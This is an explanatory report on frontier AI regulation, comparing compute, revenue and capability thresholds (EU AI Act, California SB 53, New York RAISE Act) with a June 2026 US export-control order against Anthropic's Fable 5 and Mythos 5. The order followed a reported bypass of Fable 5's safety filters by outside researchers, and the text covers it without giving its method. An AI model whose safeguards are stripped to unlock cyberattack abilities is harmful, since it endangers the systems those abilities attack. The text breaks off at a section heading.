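# Capability-Based Rules and Orders Against Named Firms in AI Risk Regulation

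## What is the difference between a rule for a class of models and an order naming one firm?

A government can limit a dangerous AI model by making a general rule for every model or developer that meets stated criteria, or by sending one company an order about its models. The two approaches differ in how much warning companies get, how fast officials can act, and how easily they can favour or punish a particular firm.

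California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have been a general rule. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) describe its terms in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. It would have applied to any model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and a later amendment added that the computing had to cost at least $100 million. Developers of such models would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The bill named no company, and any developer could have worked out roughly whether it had a duty by counting the operations in its own training run.

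In June 2026 the US government issued an order naming one firm. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter imposing export controls on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Anthropic took down two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported. The letter did not apply to other developers, even if their models were similar.

SB 1047 used a capability-based trigger, which is a published criterion, such as a test result or a stand-in for one, that subjects every model meeting it to a duty. The Commerce letter was an entity-specific order, which is a binding government decision addressed to a named company or model.

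### Whom a measure binds, and what its criterion measures

Arguments about AI regulation often conflate whom a rule or order binds with what its criterion measures. It can bind anyone who meets a criterion, or a party that an official has named. The criterion might measure what a model can do, such as how well it breaks into computer networks in a test. It might instead measure a proxy, which is something easy to count that stands in for the danger, or a feature of the developer, such as revenue or research budget. A rule can use any of these criteria and still be general.

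The best-known proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that among models of a given type, more compute goes with more ability, and that compute is fairly easy to define and verify. It adds that a high threshold automatically exempts developers who cannot spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. But compute is a rough proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had shown that catastrophe becomes likely at 10^26 operations. Most supporters of SB 1047 defended that number as a way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

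The EU's AI Act has a definition tied more closely to the danger. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, without a fixed number, and the European Commission can amend the numerical thresholds used elsewhere in the Act. Drafters have not agreed on a name for the class. Researchers tend to speak of "frontier models", President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of "dual-use foundation models", and the AI Act of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These terms are not synonyms, as LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes, so a model could fall inside one class and outside another.

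A designation combines the two, because an official decides that a named firm or model meets criteria already set out in law, and the law then attaches duties or penalties to it. Anyone can read the criteria, but a firm has no duty until an official names it. Governments use designation in finance, defence and EU digital law.

| Form | Whom it binds | What the criterion measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
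| General rule with a direct capability trigger | Every model that meets it | What the model can do | A duty for any model that passes a stated hacking test |
| General rule with a compute trigger | Every model that meets it | A proxy: training compute | SB 1047's line at 10^26 FLOP |
| Entity-based regulation | Every developer that meets it | A feature of the firm | A duty for any firm spending over $1 billion a year on AI research |
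| Designation | A firm or model that an official finds to meet the criteria | Whatever the law lists | A finding that a named bank meets the legal test for extra supervision |
| Entity-specific order | The company or model it names | Whatever the official relies on, published or not | The June 2026 letter to Anthropic |

### Why "entity-based regulation" is a rule

Ball and Ramakrishnan use "entity-based regulation" to mean a general rule based on features of the developer. This is close to the opposite of the Commerce letter, though the phrase sounds like a description of it. They proposed such a rule because they thought rules based on models would become outdated.

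Their main evidence is what happened to SB 1047's threshold. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, whose gains came from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and from extra computation when answering questions. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Counting compute was also getting harder. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, and it is unclear whether that computation belongs in the total. When a training run crashes and restarts from a saved checkpoint, a regulator has to decide whether to count the repeated computation twice. If states answered such questions differently, the law could cover a model in one state but not in another, and developers would have a reason to keep their models just under the threshold.

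Ball and Ramakrishnan also objected to triggers that refer directly to dangerous abilities. They argued that, as of mid-2025, researchers still disagreed about which properties of a model were dangerous and how to measure them. Such properties are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. A rule that regulates developers once they find a dangerous ability also gives them a reason not to look for one.

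So they would base the rule on the firm instead. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. This excludes small companies. Company budgets change more slowly than training methods, and legislators can understand budgets without technical expertise. The duties can also cover risks that are not properties of any model, such as the theft of an algorithmic secret or an employee sabotaging safety systems. US law already treats many banks and insurers this way, with different requirements for institutions of different sizes.

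A firm might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and company law have long experience with this tactic, and that it would be easy to notice in an industry where, by their count, only five to ten US firms work at the frontier. But if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a spending threshold will miss many of the developers who matter, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for those. They also allow for hybrids, such as a statute that puts firm-wide duties on any developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP.

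The proposal is still not an entity-specific order. A company that passes $1 billion comes under the rule without any official deciding that it should, and two companies with the same budget have the same duties. The distinction is weaker when the class is tiny. With only five to ten firms to consider, the drafter can guess which ones a given dollar figure will cover, and could change the figure to spare a favored firm. But the figure is public and open to debate, and it will apply to the next firm that reaches it. Ball, who co-wrote the paper and later advised the Trump administration on AI, criticized the June 2026 action, telling Axios that it showed a willingness to remove America's best models from foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly".

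### How US agencies make rules and orders

A US agency can act only under authority that Congress has delegated to it by statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains. For exports of civilian technology with military uses, that statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Within the export-control system, the Commerce Department can use an is-informed letter to notify one company that it now needs a licence for a given export.

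The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets most of the procedures that federal agencies must follow. Congress built it around a distinction between rulemaking and adjudication. In rulemaking, an agency makes a general rule for the future. ACUS's *Administrative Procedure Act*, a guide from the federal body that studies agency procedure, describes the usual steps. The agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register and takes written comments from anyone interested. It then publishes the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose, generally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

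Adjudication, which includes licensing, is an agency's decision about a particular party and ends in an order. Where a statute calls for a hearing on the record, the agency must hold something like a trial. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) prescribes virtually no procedure for other adjudication, known as informal adjudication, which the Administrative Conference of the United States calls by far the most common form of government action. Congress also exempted military and foreign affairs functions from the APA's requirements for public comment and trial-type hearings, which is relevant to AI orders that rest on national security.

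The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as reproduced by the National Archives, defines a rule as an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect", so an agency can in principle make a rule for one company. ACUS explains that Congress apparently wanted agencies to be able to set rates or approve corporate reorganisations under the looser procedures for rulemaking. In ordinary use, though, a rule is general and an order is particular.

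Many agencies hold both powers, and the leading case on choosing between them is *SEC v. Chenery* (1947). The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering plans to reorganise the company. They had committed no fraud, and no rule forbade the purchases. The Commission still refused to let them convert the shares into stock of the new company, as other holders could, and made them give up the shares at cost plus interest. The managers argued that the Commission could ban such purchases only through a general rule for the future. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and held that the choice between rule and order "lies primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency".

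The Court did say that agencies should fill the gaps in a statute by rule "as much as possible". But it said an agency needs to be able to decide case by case when it could not reasonably have foreseen the problem, when it has too little experience to commit itself to a fixed rule, or when the problem varies too much for any general rule to capture. Justice Robert Jackson, in dissent, thought this amounted to a "power to decide without law". He observed that other people who bought the same stock at the same time and price could keep it, and that the Commission could choose to overlook the next managers who did the same thing. He also mocked the majority for deferring to the Commission's experience with a problem it had never met.

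*Chenery* is still the leading case on this question, though it had less support than its reputation suggests, since only four justices joined the opinion. Lawson and Postell (2024) argue that lawyers have seriously overread the case, and that lawmaking through adjudication raises constitutional problems grave enough to justify a presumption against it. They are arguing for a change to the conventional understanding, which remains that an agency with the power both to make rules and to adjudicate may usually choose between them. If a statute grants an agency only one of these powers, *Chenery* does not give it the other.

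### What a court can do afterwards

Under the APA, a court can review an agency's action only if the action is final and Congress has neither barred review nor left the matter wholly to the agency's discretion. The court then asks whether the statute authorised the action and whether the agency followed the required procedure. It also applies arbitrary-and-capricious review, which checks whether the agency gave a real, reasoned explanation that fits its evidence. The court normally looks only at the administrative record, the documents the agency had before it when it decided. Under a principle the Supreme Court restated in *Chenery*, it can uphold the decision only on grounds the agency itself gave.

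If the agency loses, the ordinary remedy is vacatur, in which the court sets aside the agency's action and strips it of legal effect. An injunction, by contrast, orders people to do or stop doing something. Vacatur works the same way for a permit that concerns one applicant as for a regulation that affects millions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025). A court may also choose remand without vacatur, which sends the action back to the agency to fix but leaves it in force in the meantime. ACUS's *Remand Without Vacatur* defends the practice by arguing that an error serious enough to send an action back may not justify cancelling it immediately. The federal appeals court in Washington weighs how deficient the action was against how disruptive vacatur would be, a test that the Yale Journal on Regulation traces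 to a 1993 case about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

In October 2026 the government asked the Supreme Court to decide whether courts may vacate a rule for everyone, including companies that never sued (Supreme Court Report, *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association*, 2026). A win for the government would matter far more for general rules than for orders naming one company, which bind nobody else. If one developer then defeated a compute threshold, the court might excuse only that developer and leave its competitors bound.

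### The main considerations on each side

A general rule gives developers notice, so each can read the threshold before paying for a training run and know that its competitors face the same one. Public comment gives the agency a chance to learn of its mistakes. Axios described the US approach of mid-2026 as company-specific interventions with few published standards, in which companies can end up "navigating personalities and broader politics as much as policy". ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* goes further, saying that the administration was regularly preventing model releases on "unspecified criteria". ARI is an advocacy group with its own blueprint for federal AI governance, so its description is hardly neutral, but the Axios reporting is consistent with it. Unpublished criteria also make unequal treatment hard to prove, because a company cannot show that a rival met the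 same test if it does not know what the test was. Publication does not prevent regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated firms' interests over the public's, because firms can still lobby over where the threshold is set.

An order's main advantage is speed, since it can take effect the day an official signs it. It can also fit the danger more closely by dealing with a fault in one model and leaving alone every other model of the same size. A compute threshold might miss a model like o1-mini and, as computing gets cheaper, cover models well behind the frontier. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric as well as updating the number. Even so, a dangerous ability can appear between updates, and an agency confined to its published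 triggers would have to wait for the next one. The Supreme Court's three reasons for case-by-case action fit that situation well, but two of them weaken with repeated use. An agency can say once or twice that it did not foresee a kind of danger and lacked experience with it. After several orders about the same kind of danger, it can only argue that the models differ too much for any rule to cover them.

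## What happened when the US government restricted two named models in June 2026?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The Commerce Department restricted both models on June 12.

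Officials already distrusted Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. There had also been trouble over access to an earlier Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations due to receive the model, got the list approved, and then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off the firm's access when the government asked, but the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

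### From the first letter to the withdrawal

On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The White House asked the NSA to help review the problem, and the agency confirmed that the safeguards could be stripped away, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026). At 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The models were still up when Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

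In an is-informed letter, Lutnick told Anthropic that, until further notice, it needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter, carried by NewsTimes as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone worldwide, including Americans.

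Lutnick wrote again on June 26, two weeks after his first letter. (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the gap at one week, which doesn't match the dates.) He let Anthropic supply Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, without a licence to "certain trusted partners" named in an annex, and to the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

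On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1. In his letter, which Frenkel and Swanson quote, he credited Anthropic with steps taken "in close coordination with the US government" to address the risks. One step was a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company also promised government testers early access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Another developer could not have learned from the episode how to avoid a similar order or get one lifted.

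### The two legal authorities

Lutnick relied first on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which directs the Commerce Secretary to control exports of emerging technologies essential to national security. The Secretary can do this through interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". Commerce had never used the power before, according to an export-control expert in Dawn's reprint of a Reuters report, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

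The text covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Subsection (a), as printed in the U.S. Code, sets up a process for several departments to identify such technologies together. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether controls would work, and they must allow a period for public notice and comment. On a plain reading, an interim control can come before a full regulation but not before the identification. A court might read "interim" more generously, since a control that has to wait for public comment is of little use in an emergency.

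Lutnick's second authority was 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. It lets BIS notify an individual company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and adds two country groups by cross-reference. Officials review licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so a company that needs a licence is unlikely to get one.

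Lutnick's requirement applied to users in Canada just as it did to users in China. A practical argument for this is that an intelligence service can open an account from a third country. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but called a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says Commerce has fairly regularly used is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often as a first step towards a public rule. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign customer of a product that had faced no export controls.

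### Is remote access an export?

Both authorities apply to exports and transfers, and using a model over the internet is probably neither. A Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers.

BIS had considered similar arrangements in three advisory opinions. In 2009 it concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud is a service outside the EAR. In 2011 it concluded that cloud providers do not become deemed exporters by employing foreign IT staff, according to Nixon Peabody (2011). A deemed export is a release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which the EAR treat as an export to that person's home country. In 2014 BIS extended the reasoning to software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it, according to DeButts (2014). All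 three opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick signed his letter.

Many in Congress also thought the law had a gap. In January 2026 the House voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Its sponsor said that export controls as written "do not apply to remote access of items" (Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House*, 2026). The bill was still pending in late June. But one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and a sponsor has an incentive to stress the gap the bill would fill. The advisory opinions are stronger evidence because they record how the agency itself read the law.

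Commerce could try to avoid the problem by arguing about what it was controlling. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out three possibilities. The weights fit the definition of technology best, but controlling them would reach only foreign employees with direct access. The model's answers might also qualify, since the EAR count "information necessary" to develop or use controlled items as technology, and some answers could help someone build tools for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted, which the two sides disputed. The third possibility is that access itself is the export, but Rozenshtein thought the law on this was far from clear.

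Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers another argument for the government. Commerce might say that access to a model gradually hands over the technology, because a rival laboratory can question the model on a huge scale and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. But the EAR do not treat giving a foreigner a program's object code, the version a machine runs, as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the human-readable source. If that laborious extraction does not count, it is hard to see why distillation should. The essay also discusses a ban on controlling "informational materials", which it describes as a limit on US sanctions law that the EAR lack. But section 4817(b)(4) seems to import that limit, because it forbids the Secretary to use this power on technology described in the same part of the sanctions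 statute.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on June 15, before the letter's text was public. Later commentators were more critical, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to have the order set aside, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

### What each side said had happened

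David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI czar, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a bypass that gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or pull the model, and he refused. Sacks said the government had imposed the export control reluctantly. An official told Axios that hours of talks early on June 12 had failed to persuade the company. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained of Anthropic's "recklessness", and several sources said the government had warned the company that this release would be the first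 test of the president's new executive order on AI.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account. It says the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the results were minor and could be produced by other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also says no tester had found a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and that the first call came with a deadline but no details.

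Anthropic also said it had cleared the launch with the government, but accounts from its side differed. The company claimed "explicit approval" in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), while two days earlier a source close to it had told Axios only that officials had received several notices of the release and had not objected. The difference matters for judging whether the government reversed a decision or had never made one.

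The public evidence favours Anthropic on how serious this bypass was. The company later tested other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what was in it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

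The comparison with weaker models may not answer the government's concern. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, the danger was what the model could do without its safeguards, and a small breach mattered because it suggested that a larger one was possible. GPT-5.5 could produce the same minor results, but a larger breach would not expose Mythos-level abilities. The NSA's conclusion would support the government here if it meant that users could reach the model's full abilities, but press accounts do not describe the tests behind it. Anthropic replied that every safeguard in the industry is open to some narrow bypass, so recalling models on this basis would halt nearly all new releases. That is a strong objection if the government was in fact applying this standard. In his letter, Lutnick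 cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but did not specify how large a breach would be too large.

### Questions from Congress

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which legal authorities he relied on, and whether the department had completed the interagency process and given the public notice that ECRA requires for emerging technologies. (They cited section 4817(b)(2)(B) for this requirement, but it is in 4817(a)(2).) They also requested the facts behind the finding of a military-intelligence risk, the technical evaluations, the names of the bodies that took part in them, and the results of any tests of other models against the same standard.

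They also asked when and how officials had first raised their concerns with the developer, and whether officials had given it the evidence and a chance to fix the problem before the order. They asked for the criteria for rescinding the licence requirement, restoring public access and granting a licence, and who would decide. Finally, they asked whether other developers had received or would receive such letters, and whether a general control would go through notice-and-comment rulemaking. A published rule would have had to answer most of these questions before it took effect. The members asked for a reply by June 26.

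Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, faced some of the same questions at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on July 14. His prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), did not mention Anthropic, but committee members did. He told them that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but is-informed letters do not need their formal sign-off. He would not confirm that Jassy had called the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, which he attributed to the government's own evaluation of the risk. When pressed on whether BIS had done that evaluation itself, he said that CAISI, another part of Commerce, was responsible for assessments.

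Kessler may be right about sign-off, but section 4817(a) sets out a separate process for deciding whether a technology belongs under the statute. An agency's freedom to send a letter without other departments' approval does not settle that question. The NSA, the Treasury and the White House had all been involved in the days before the order, so other parts of government plainly had a say, but no formal procedure obliged them to set out their reasons.

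### Was Anthropic singled out?

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and opened a limited preview on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that the first group would have 20 partners, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

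There is reason to suspect that the government singled Anthropic out. Only Anthropic received a binding order with penalties, and it was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with the company. Sacks denied that the order had any connection with the dispute, according to Fortune (2026).

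An unwritten general policy explains more of what happened than the government's feud with Anthropic does. The day after the order, and well before the request to OpenAI became public, an official told Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration. Twelve days later, a source gave a similar reason for the request to OpenAI, saying that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that this was what happened with "models of that caliber". OpenAI had no comparable feud with the government, yet its model still went only to customers whom officials had cleared. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the GPT-5.6 news that Anthropic had not been a special case.

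The policy treated the two companies differently, however. OpenAI received a request before launch and could plan around it, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that the public was already using. Timing explains part of the difference, since a release that has already happened cannot be staggered. But Anthropic had told officials about the June 9 launch in advance, and there is no sign that officials asked for a limited preview then. Even if hostility towards Anthropic did not create the policy, it may have influenced the choice of an order over a request, and the public evidence cannot rule this out. The threshold that officials described, "Mythos level", does little to settle the question, because it is a comparison with one company's product and developers could not look up the score at which their own models would reach it.

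The order to Anthropic also showed other companies that the government could back a request with restrictions. When a member of the committee asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory come forward under a voluntary framework, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Asked whether the administration would establish public, industry-wide rules for evaluating frontier models, he said "I think that's going to happen", as Swift (2026) reported in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for "covered frontier models" in early August and declined to publish it.

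## What triggers do existing AI laws use?

When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the European Union and California already had general AI laws with published triggers in force. New York had passed one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators aimed all three laws at the most capable models but based the triggers on training compute, revenue or number of users. Executive Order 14409 is the only US measure that tests directly for a dangerous ability, and the government keeps the threshold secret.

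| Measure | What it covers | Main duties | Who can change the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | General-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | European Commission | In application since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a report on each model; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | California Legislature | In force since January 2026 |
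| New York RAISE Act | The same two tests as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus registration and a fee for large developers | New York Legislature | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models above a classified level of hacking ability | None that binds; developers may give the government up to 30 days' access | Director of the NSA, after consulting other officials | Framework finished in August 2026, unpublished |

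### The EU's presumption at 10^25

Article 51 of the AI Act sets out two ways for a general-purpose model to count as one "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to the EU's market, public safety or society. The first, according to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, is to have high-impact capabilities, as judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" such as benchmarks. The second is for the Commission to decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

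Annex XIII lists the factors for the Commission's decision, including the number of parameters (the model's weights), the size and quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, and benchmark results. The Commission also considers how many people and businesses use the model, and a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Even this more open-ended route therefore combines evidence of what a model can do with measures chosen because they are easy to count.

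In practice, most providers will first check the compute threshold. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then making. A provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it has, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. According to the compliance guide *EU AI Act*, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. Providers of models well below the threshold have lighter duties, such as documentation and a summary of training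 content. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a marker for these models, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. It must do so when the figure no longer reflects the state of the art. In the official text as of July 27, 2026, Article 51 was unchanged, although the Digital Omnibus package had amended other parts of the Act. The classification rules have applied since August 2, 2025. As enacted in 2024, the Act let the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2, 2026.

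### Compute and revenue in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review, and is narrower than the bill the governor vetoed in 2024. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which gives the law's text, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU figure. The count includes any fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) and reinforcement learning that the developer adds later.

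Anyone who trains or begins to train such a model is a "frontier developer". When it releases a model, the developer must publish a short report on matters such as intended uses and restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as expert help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

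Under the revenue test, a developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, summarise their risk assessments with each release, and regularly report to the state on risks from using their models internally. The Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But the penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that fails to publish its report breaks the law without facing that fine.

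This is close to the hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan allowed for. A model's capabilities matter in SB 53 only at a later stage. Each large developer must describe in its framework the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and the state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. Compute and revenue therefore determine which companies must set their own capability thresholds.

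New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used different tests. An early text published by the New York State Senate covered models above 10^26 operations whose computing cost more than $100 million, and models distilled from them. The version the governor signed in December 2025 applied a $5 million cost test to some of these distilled models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The governor negotiated an amendment and signed it on March 27, 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's 10^26 and $500 million tests and has no clause on distillation.

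New York's requirements are stricter than California's in a few ways. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. They may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. This is a registration requirement, and the model itself does not need the office's approval. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, again only for large developers.

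Neither state lets an official change the thresholds. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the legislature each year, starting by January 1, 2027. New York's office will make recommendations from 2028 and can write rules to implement the Act, including extra reporting requirements, but the 10^26 and $500 million figures are set in the statute. Neither law lets an official hold back a model because of what it can do, so no state official could have used either law to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026.

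### Could federal law displace the state triggers?

SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the Trump administration has pressed for a federal law that would pre-empt state rules. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the administration issued an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, then a legislative framework in March 2026 that urged Congress to set a uniform national standard. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, but it can direct the Justice Department to sue. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the RAISE Act could face such a challenge.

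Congress has clearer power to pre-empt state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Both bills were still drafts in mid-September. If Congress passed something like the Senate version, a federal power to block releases would replace state disclosure duties, and the definition of an unsafe model would matter far more than the current thresholds do.

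### Executive Order 14409 and its secret threshold

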